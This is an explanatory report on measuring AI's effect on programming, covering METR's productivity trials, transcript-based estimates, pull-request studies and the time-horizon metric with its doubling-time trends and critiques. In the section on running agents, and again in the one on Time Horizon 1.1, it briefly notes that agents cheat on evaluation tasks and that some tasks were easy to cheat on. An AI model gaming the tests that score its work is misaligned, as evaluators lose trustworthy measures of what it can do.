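An independent reanalysis of METR's published data gives some idea of how well programmers' predictions matched the time AI saved. Overall, tasks took about 6% less time with AI. Tasks on which programmers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour took 12% less time, and the others took 5% less. The largest estimated saving for any one programmer was 25%. If half of the people and tasks are missing from the data, and the missing half resembles the cases with the largest measured gains, the overall saving would be about 20%.

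That figure is a rough and deliberately high guess. For example, the choice of a one-hour cutoff widened the difference between the groups. The figure could still be too low, though, because it is extrapolated only from tasks that people were willing to do without AI.

### Problems after the coin flip

Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If the abandoned tasks were the hardest, the comparison makes AI look less helpful than it is. METR knows which tasks were abandoned, but not which ones people never submitted.

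Agents also made it harder to say how long a task took. Suppose a programmer spends 10 minutes giving an agent instructions, works on something else for an hour while it runs, and then spends 20 minutes checking the result. The task took either 30 minutes or 90. If it would have taken an hour without AI, the time ratio is 0.5 or 1.5, depending on which number the programmer writes down. Some participants told METR they had trouble with this. Others said the finished work differed in quality, or in how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, so even correctly recorded times might not be comparable.

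In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR says the new data suggest that recent models speed programmers up materially, though it calls the method unreliable. That claim goes further than the estimates in the table, which don't establish a speed-up on their own because both intervals include zero. The case for a speed-up rests on what participants told METR and on the likely direction of the bias. METR's judgment seems reasonable, but it leaves the size of the effect almost entirely open.

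### Trials that people might still join

METR listed six ways to continue: short intensive trials, assignment by person, fixed tasks, usage records, questionnaires and tests of agents working alone.

A short trial, perhaps with better pay, might attract people who would refuse to give up AI for months. But it would be expensive, since a single observation of the 20-hour task would cost METR $3,000 at the first trial's rate of pay. Participants could also easily postpone long tasks until the trial was over, and a short trial can't measure gains that take months to develop.

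If METR instead assigned each person to work either with or without AI for the whole trial, participants would have less reason to be selective about their tasks. But taking part would appeal even less to anyone who dislikes working without AI, since they might have to do so throughout. If people quit after learning their assignment, the two groups would no longer be comparable. The design also needs far more people, because differences in speed between programmers no longer cancel out.

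Giving everyone the same task keeps participants from withholding work, but it makes the result depend on that task. People can still refuse to join because they might be assigned to the group without AI.

METR seems to have been slow to return to trials. Its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June lists a survey, observational evidence and economic modeling on this question, but no new experiment with programmers. A pilot followed in November, which avoids the problem of participants refusing to work without AI by giving it to all of them.

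In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a script run faster. The script fine-tunes an AI model, meaning it further trains a model that has already been trained. METR randomly assigned participants to use one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8x (8/4.4).

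This figure is the uplift from a newer model over an older one, so it isn't comparable with the other figures for AI against no AI. If Opus 4.6 gave a 1.5x speed-up over no AI on this task, Fable 5 would give 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7x, but measuring the 1.5x would again require people to work without AI. The missing baseline matters less to someone who wants to know how much each new model adds, as long as an older model is still available for comparison.

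Counting only active human time resolves the confusion over waiting, but it makes a model look faster if it gets more done while the person is away, even if the job takes just as long by the calendar. The choice of task may also favor strong agents. A script's running time is easy to check, and according to METR's report for March to June, optimization is among the kinds of work agents do best, while they are much weaker where strategic judgment matters. The speed-up could well be smaller on research that has no such easily checked measure.

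### Questions without a control group

Researchers can use questionnaires without asking anyone to give up AI, but METR's survey showed that people have difficulty estimating what they would have achieved without it. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps measure changes in AI's effect more than the size of that effect. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 answered both times. Most reported that AI reduced the time they spent on the usual development tasks, with 82% reporting this for writing code. They seemed to be shifting their effort towards directing the AI and checking its output.

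The answers ran from "Much less" to "Much more", so they can't be converted into hours. The questionnaire also has a version of METR's problem, because only people currently using AI assistants could take part in either round. Anyone who had tried one and given up was missing from the results.

METR has suggested a more demanding questionnaire. It would ask people how much money they would want to give up their AI tools, and METR would then take the tools away from some of them for a month. People might answer more carefully if they could lose access. METR would also put the question to employers.

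Tests of agents working alone avoid the refusal problem entirely, but they don't measure time saved.

### Estimating time from transcripts

People who won't work without AI do leave detailed records of working with it. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions from January 2026 to calculate the *time savings factor* behind its estimates for seven staff members:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

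METR measured the time people spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed at least one message, counting each period once even if several sessions were open. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, it had GPT-4o summarize the transcripts and GPT-5 judge how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the same successful output. METR instructed GPT-5 to ignore failed attempts, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

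The results, from about 1.5x to 13x, are soft upper limits on the real gains. METR compared GPT-5's estimates with 34 human ones and found that GPT-5's were typically within a factor of two or three, and usually too high. That is accurate enough to distinguish no gain from a tenfold one, but not 1.2x from 1.5x. The way time spent was measured may also inflate the results, since someone who reads code for half an hour without typing appears not to be working. When METR asked several staff members for their own estimates over a few days, all of them gave lower figures than those based on the transcripts.

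Much of the apparent time saving can also come from "Cadillac tasks", which people wouldn't do without AI. METR looked at eight pull requests by one staff member and found that about three and a half of them wouldn't have existed without AI. These accounted for about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI. If that work had no value, the person's speedup factor would fall by nearly half.

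The staff member with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once on active days, compared with 1.05 to 1.5 for the others. METR takes this as a hint that its trials, which had people do one task at a time, may understate what AI can contribute. But people who run several agents may give the extra ones less important work.

Epoch AI has made similar estimates from the public records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also treats them as upper limits, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

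The bias can remain even when researchers adjust for the share of work that involves AI. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) examines an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by roughly 17%. They found regular use of Claude in about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut task time by 80%, a fivefold speed-up, which gives a gain of about 0.11 × ln 5. METR objects that the speed-up comes from the specific requests people sent to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work. Someone may translate one paragraph five times faster with Claude and still do most translations without it.

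### A company that doubled its pull requests

Counts of finished work don't require anyone to estimate hours. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had unlimited access to Cursor and, from around that time, Claude Code.

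Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09x, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Estimates of how much of that increase was due to AI depend on the comparison used.

| Comparison | Increase in pull requests |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09x |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72x |
| The same, after removing changes common to everyone in a given month | 1.46x |
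| Adopters against colleagues who had not yet adopted, averaged over time | 1.14x or 1.18x |

The two figures in the last row come from different statistical methods, and neither is significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues prefer 1.46x. They argue that the lowest estimates attribute too much of the company-wide surge in early 2026 to the time period rather than to growing AI use. That is plausible, but the data can't show whether it is right. The early adopters were far more productive than their colleagues even before they used AI, so the comparison relies on the assumption that both groups' output would have followed the same trend without it.

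In the preferred estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer adopted AI, and most of the remaining gain came as they used it more. This could be because people get better with practice, or because busy developers produce more AI-written code, so that high output causes heavy use. The models may also have improved, since Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 during the study. The company's records don't show who used which model. When He and colleagues tested for an effect of an imaginary release in August 2025, a month without a new model, the estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases.

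Developers probably did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. They were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Adopting AI tools raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance.

Developers produced more pull requests, but spending on Claude Code also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't undo changes more often, which is some reassurance about quality, but the rate of undone changes wouldn't reveal working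 code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also did not measure the value of the additional code.

### From more code to more software

Other companies seem to have had more trouble with the extra reviewing. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but there was no statistically significant increase in completed software. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.0 days to 10.5. Chen and Stratton also found that reviewers asked for revisions more often after companies adopted agents. The company in He and colleagues' study avoided some of this delay by having software do much of the reviewing.

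Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the same attenuation among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for hosting code. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each developer who adopted AI with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The figures below are their estimates of the combined effect of autocompletion and of agents that work either alongside the developer or independently.

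| Output | With all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The estimated increase is 180% when counting commits and 30% when counting releases, and both figures could be correct. Neither comes from a randomized trial, so part of the increase may arise because people adopt a new tool just as they start an ambitious project. Matching on earlier activity reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The estimate for autocompletion alone, about 40% more commits, does fall within the interval that Cui and colleagues found for pull requests in randomized trials.

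Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by *weak links*. Software needs both code and human work such as reviewing, and a surplus of one is a poor replacement for the other. Economists express this as an *elasticity of substitution*, which is low when two inputs are hard to exchange. The researchers estimate it at 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights,

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

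If the two inputs, code and other work, both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also did more of the other work.

The same assumption determines how much uplift to infer from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies an uplift of more than 2x for individual researchers. In the earlier example of an engineer whose value is the square root of documents times pull requests, producing eight times the pull requests and the same number of documents would give an uplift of √8, or 2.8x. The formula with an elasticity of 0.25 gives 1.26x for the same increase in code. An elasticity estimated from GitHub may not apply to an AI company's research, where much of the code runs experiments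 and never becomes a product. The eightfold increase could therefore correspond to very different amounts of uplift.

Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit if nobody uses the software. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them. The available data can't show which explanation is right, and they exclude software that companies write for their own use.

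## Measuring the longest task an agent can finish alone

To test agents working alone, researchers still have to time people doing each task without AI, but they can reuse those times for every new model. METR combines the times with each agent's results to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed at a given rate, such as half the time.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because benchmark scores are hard to compare over time. New models often master a benchmark soon after it appears, and 60% on the old benchmark can't be compared with 60% on its harder replacement. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on the same scale as agents that write whole programs.

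On METR's tasks, the time an expert needs strongly predicts whether a model succeeds, even though task length seems a crude measure of difficulty, since a long task can be easy. METR's 2025 blog post defends the measure on the grounds that agents fail more often at stringing many actions together than at any single step.

### The tasks

The original suite had 170 tasks from three collections. HCAST contributed 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one minute to about 30 hours. RE-Bench contributed seven machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take people 1 to 30 seconds, because even the one-minute tasks were too long for measuring models from before 2023.

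| Human time | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies about 30 times faster, using code for graphics processors |

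Every task comes with all the instructions and files it requires, and a program scores the result. Some tasks are scored only as success or failure. For those with a continuous score, METR sets a threshold for success. Each of the 170 tasks has been completed by at least one person, so none is impossible.

A task also has to be a single piece of work. METR's idea of a long task is something like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

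### Timing people

METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to do the tasks as fast as they can. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who completed it successfully. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the times and converts back. This gives one slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If three people take one, one and eight hours, the ordinary average is 3.3 hours and the geometric mean is two hours.

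Counting only successes leaves out nearly half of the attempts on the longer tasks in the original study, where people succeeded in 286 of 558. If those who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded times are too short. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis with code written almost entirely by AI, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

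The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times. If every human time is 30% too short, every horizon is also 30% too short, and the doubling time stays the same. In all of ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But the reanalysis couldn't test for errors that depend on task length. For example, if METR gave the longer, harder tasks to stronger people, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easier tasks, and the doubling time could be wrong.

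### Running the agent

To act as an agent, a model needs a *scaffold*, which is software that gives it tools, carries out its commands and returns the results. METR first tries the model on a small practice set of tasks, chooses a scaffold and fixes spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process.

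The whole process takes at least one or two weeks, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Software and human reviewers check the runs for cheating, which complicates the results for some recent models. METR doesn't test every release, so a model's absence from the page doesn't necessarily mean it is weak.

### From successes and failures to a horizon

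For each agent, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

P is the probability that the agent completes a task, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of times t has to double to reach h. The slope, b, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. METR fits the curve by choosing the h and b that best account for the agent's successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task in a group of similar ones, such as crosswords of different sizes, so that the group doesn't dominate the result.

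Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. At a success rate of 80%, the exponential term has to equal 0.25, so

0.6 × (log₂ 120 − log₂ t) = ln 4 = 1.386

Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings, and 120/2^2.31 is about 24. The agent's 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. For other lengths, the same curve gives these success rates:

| Human time | Predicted success |
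|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

Success declines gradually, so an agent with a two-hour horizon will fail some half-hour tasks and complete some that take a person all day.

A slope of 0.6 is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically about five times shorter than 50% horizons. But the slope varies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that in December 2025 METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.4. The 80% horizon was no better than that of older models, so someone who wanted reliable help with half-hour tasks would have gained little from the record 50% horizon.

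Many users would like to know the horizon at a 99% success rate. With the slope of 0.6, it would be about 36 seconds for the agent in the example. METR doesn't report this horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could badly distort the estimate.

### What a success rate of 50% means

An agent's 50% success rate comes partly from tasks it always completes or always fails, and partly from tasks it completes only some of the time. METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and looked at its results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of these tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which are the only tasks where running it again would help.

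This pattern doesn't fit the simplest theory of why agents fail long tasks, which is that every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake. If that risk were 1% per minute, an agent would complete half of all 69-minute tasks and 80% of 22-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon instead of a fifth. It would also complete only 0.4% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 14% in the table. A task's length evidently matters, but so do other features that METR's formula leaves out.

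The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) drops this assumption and estimates the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but the assumption holds fairly well outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement in a model could quickly raise its horizon through the 2-to-30-minute range, which would look like a leap on METR's chart.

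### How uncertain one horizon is

METR calculates its confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. It draws a random sample from its data, in which some tasks and runs appear more than once and others not at all, and refits the curve. Repeating this many times shows how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks and runs in the data.

The intervals can be very wide. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein, who helped develop the measure at METR, as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The model completed some of the hardest tasks in the suite and failed too few for METR to establish an upper limit.

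### Difficulty, not running time

The hours on METR's time-horizon chart are how long a person takes to do the tasks, and they indicate how difficult the tasks are. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up less. People often mistake the time horizon for the length of time an agent can keep working. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, made this mistake when it told readers that the chart shows how long they can expect a system to work before it gets lost, gets stuck or needs help.

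An agent's running time is a poor measure of its horizon. An agent can run for 48 hours and still fail at a task that a person could do in half an hour.

The chart's hours also reflect how long tasks take METR's testers, who know the field but not the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors issues from METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A task that takes such a contractor two hours could take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do an employee's daily work, even in programming.

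This difference helps to reconcile METR's horizons with its first trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the main models they used, had a horizon of about an hour. The programmers expected their tasks to take almost two hours without AI, but they knew their projects well. If newcomers to those projects would also take 5 to 18 times as long, they would have needed roughly 10 to 36 hours, far more than the model could usually manage alone. This calculation is rough because the ratio comes from a small set of tasks at METR. The model also only had to help the programmers, not replace them.

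### From horizons to a doubling time

To measure the trend, METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fits a line:

log₂ h = a + r × release date

The slope r is the number of doublings per unit of time, and the doubling time is 1/r. Lee's summary of METR's results gives enough figures for a rough estimate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. Thirty-five months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. That is a 180-fold increase, or 7.5 doublings, so the doubling time is 4.7 months. If we start instead from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 40 minutes in December 2024, the horizon doubled 4.2 times in 14 months, or once every 3.4 months. METR's fit uses more models than these, but its estimate also depends on the starting date.

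Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. The horizon at 80% success grew at a similar rate. Without the very short tasks, growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period. An exponential trend fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself rises. METR has also considered a curve that eventually levels off, but there is no sign of a slowdown in the data, so any estimate of the ceiling would be little more than a guess.

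Because time horizons grow exponentially and fast, errors in their measured length matter less for forecasts. If the true horizons were ten times shorter than METR's, reaching any given length would take another 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at seven months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues extended the trend and projected that the horizon would reach 167 hours, a month of work, between late 2028 and early 2031. They warned that the growth rate could change and that their tasks might not represent real work.

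### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced the original suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 others, bringing the total from 170 to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to cheat on. The number of tasks estimated to take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

METR used the new suite to retest models it had already measured. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals for the new estimates.

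| Model | Old suite | New suite | Interval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32 to 106 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 | +11% |

(METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, so later versions of these figures differ.)

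The models were the same as before, but the older ones now scored lower and the newer ones higher, which made the trend steeper. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months apart, the old estimates give 5.7 doublings and the new ones 6.5. The changes to the tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.6 months to 4.9.

METR's own fits show the same effect.

| Models released | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
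|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row is a weak test of how the new suite affects the long-term trend, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. METR describes the change in the second row as 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time is about 20% shorter, so there are about 26% more doublings per year.

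METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but this mattered less. Three models had nearly the same horizons on the new tasks with either program.

The most likely explanation is that METR changed what it was measuring. It believes the new tasks differ slightly in their mix of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. The new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is less reassuring than it seems, because METR calculated that interval as if it might have drawn a completely different set of tasks, while the two suites share most of their tasks.

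The estimated doubling time depends even more on the starting date than on the task suite. METR's new figures in January showed horizons doubling every 196, 131 or 89 days, depending on the starting date. The shorter doubling times might mean that progress has sped up, but they come from later starting dates and so rest on fewer models, and METR gives no confidence interval for the estimate since 2024.

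### The update of November 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 soon became too easy. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and presented results for abilities that matter in AI research.

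*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old suite. The exponential trend has continued on tasks with results that a program can check, but models still do worse when the work depends on judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

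A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, means growth of about 10x a year. That is slower than the 89-day doubling time since 2024 in Time Horizon 1.1, but it isn't evidence of a slowdown, because METR has changed the tasks again and the two figures may cover different periods. The original chart, in the March 2025 paper, showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as some press reports say. Four months is closer to what METR later found for models released since 2023.

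The reported work week is also difficult to compare with earlier results. If it means 40 hours, it falls within the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, which extended to 66 hours, so these two estimates alone can't show that the horizon grew. Forty hours is 3.3 times the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, or 1.7 doublings, which would take about six months at the new rate. That is close to the time between the two models' releases, in February and September.

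Other researchers have estimated the latest models' horizons without running METR's tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for each model, combines results from many benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reports that a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR measured. Naam also describes an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that used Anthropic's internal version of the index and put the best available models at 30 to 40 hours, close to the reported work week. Such estimates assume that the relationship between index and horizon continues beyond the models used to find it. Naam thinks both METR's chart and these extrapolations greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

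The faster trend moves the forecasts much earlier. Going from 40 hours to the month of work that Kwa and colleagues considered, 167 hours, takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven and a half months at the new rate. Starting from September 2026, agents would get there in the spring of 2027, more than a year before the earliest date in their range. This date depends on two numbers from press reports and on the trend continuing, but it shows how much halving the doubling time changes a forecast.

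### Horizons for other kinds of work

METR's headline horizons come from tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Most of the original tasks involve only text, because the models were better with text than with images. An agent with a two-hour horizon on these tasks may fail at much shorter tasks that require it to read a chart or use a program designed for people.

METR later studied other fields and found similar exponential trends but different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Two orders of magnitude, a factor of 100, would separate a two-hour horizon from a 72-second one. A single horizon for "AI" would therefore mean little unless the kind of work were specified.

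If growth rates are similar, we can also express the differences as delays. A field in which agents' horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, and at one doubling every four months it would reach today's software horizon in a little over two years. But similar growth in the past doesn't guarantee this. AI companies have made much of their recent progress in coding and math through reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and receives a reward for correct answers. This is harder in fields where nobody can check the answer quickly.

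To test how much the trend depended on their choice of software tasks, Kwa and colleagues also repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems for which people had estimated the working time. The trend was again exponential, with an even shorter doubling time. The doubling time may be shorter because the estimates were too low for the easy problems. If a ten-minute problem is labelled as taking five minutes, early models that could solve only such problems appear to have half their true horizon. The trend then starts too low, which makes later progress look faster.

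In another test, they rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether conditions change during the work or whether resources are limited. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. Even the messier tasks came with clear instructions and an automatic score, so the results are weak evidence about work that has neither.

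## Checking whether a time horizon can be trusted

METR's confidence intervals account for random variation in which tasks and runs went into an estimate, but not for errors from a badly fitted curve, cheating by the agent, wrong figures for how long tasks take people, or tests that accept unusable work. Critics have raised all of these problems, and METR concedes much of their criticism.

### Too few long tasks

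To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks the model usually completes and others it usually fails. When there are too few of the harder tasks, the interval around the estimate extends much further above it than below. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a METR note on the measure's limits, one of the original paper's main authors said they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5.

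Shashwat Goel points out in *How to game the METR plot* (2025) that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models' horizons fell during 2025. Six of those tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests, took people two to four hours, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of them. It solved about 60% of the tasks that took one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because the failures on the longer tasks lowered the curve. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking for safety reasons. If that guess is right, the horizon partly reflected Anthropic's policy on hacking.

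Sparse data can also create an apparent leap. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was about 4.5 months ahead of the trend. A commenter on Goel's post looked at the model's raw success rates in each range of task lengths and judged by eye that it was only a month or two ahead. A real jump should show up in the success rates as well as in the fitted horizon, so anyone who suspects a step change can make the same check.

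METR responded by adding tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.2 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which METR (2026) credits to the larger suite. But only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, so the suite had almost no tasks that a model with a longer horizon would be likely to fail. This is why METR attached its warning about measurements above 16 hours. In a discussion under *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a reply explains that new tasks are especially hard to produce because they need long human baselines, and that several researcher-years had already gone into an incomplete set.

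Comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the horizons themselves, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Even so, according to the METR note, it makes little sense to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% longer than the previous best.

### What the curve contributes

When few tasks are longer than the horizon, the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If a model completes 75% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 7.1 hours with a slope of 0.6, but 9.2 hours, or 29% longer, with a slope of 0.5.

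In March 2026, METR found an error of roughly this size in its own work, caused by a mistake in the *regularization*, a penalty that discourages a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with Claude Opus 4.6 falling from about 14.5 hours to 12. That change is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but larger than many of the gaps between models that people treat as news.

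The curve also ties together a model's horizons at different success rates. METR fits only two numbers per model, so if a model starts to solve some very long tasks, the whole curve flattens, and its 80% horizon can fall even if it does no worse on short tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's low 80% horizon of 27 minutes may therefore understate how reliable it was on half-hour tasks. Its actual success rate on those tasks would be better evidence. The METR note recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough data. METR kept the simpler one because it had too few tasks to fit a flexible curve well, wanted a method that people could easily understand, and needs about 300,000 fits to reproduce its results.

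Fithian's more flexible model predicted held-out results better than METR's. Fithian also suggests publishing diagnostic plots alongside the horizons so readers can see where the fit is poor.

Goel objected, more radically, that the exponential trend might follow almost automatically from the formula. He took each model's overall accuracy, ignored which tasks it had solved, assumed a fixed slope of 0.7, and still recovered exponential growth. In response, a METR employee fitted a different kind of curve and got the same trend. Another commenter estimated success at each task length using only tasks of about that length. This widened the intervals, but the trend remained, and Goel came to think the choice of curve probably didn't matter.

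The METR employee attributed the exponential growth in time horizons to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' overall scores rising at a roughly steady rate. Equal gains in score therefore multiply the horizon by about the same factor. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for OpenAI's o3, 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon almost tripled over that nine-point rise.

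So the formula isn't the problem, but whether the tripling or the nine points better describes the improvement still depends on how well human time tracks difficulty for an AI. Across all the tasks, human time explained 83% of the variation in models' average success. When a commenter removed the tasks that take people only seconds, human time explained about half, though the slope hardly changed. One of the paper's authors replied, correctly, that narrowing the range of lengths always lowers such a figure. Still, for tasks longer than about a minute, length leaves much of their difficulty for an AI unexplained.

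A METR researcher also conceded in that discussion that doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily make a model feel twice as good. The user may have to step in half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more unfamiliar code and the failures are more complicated.

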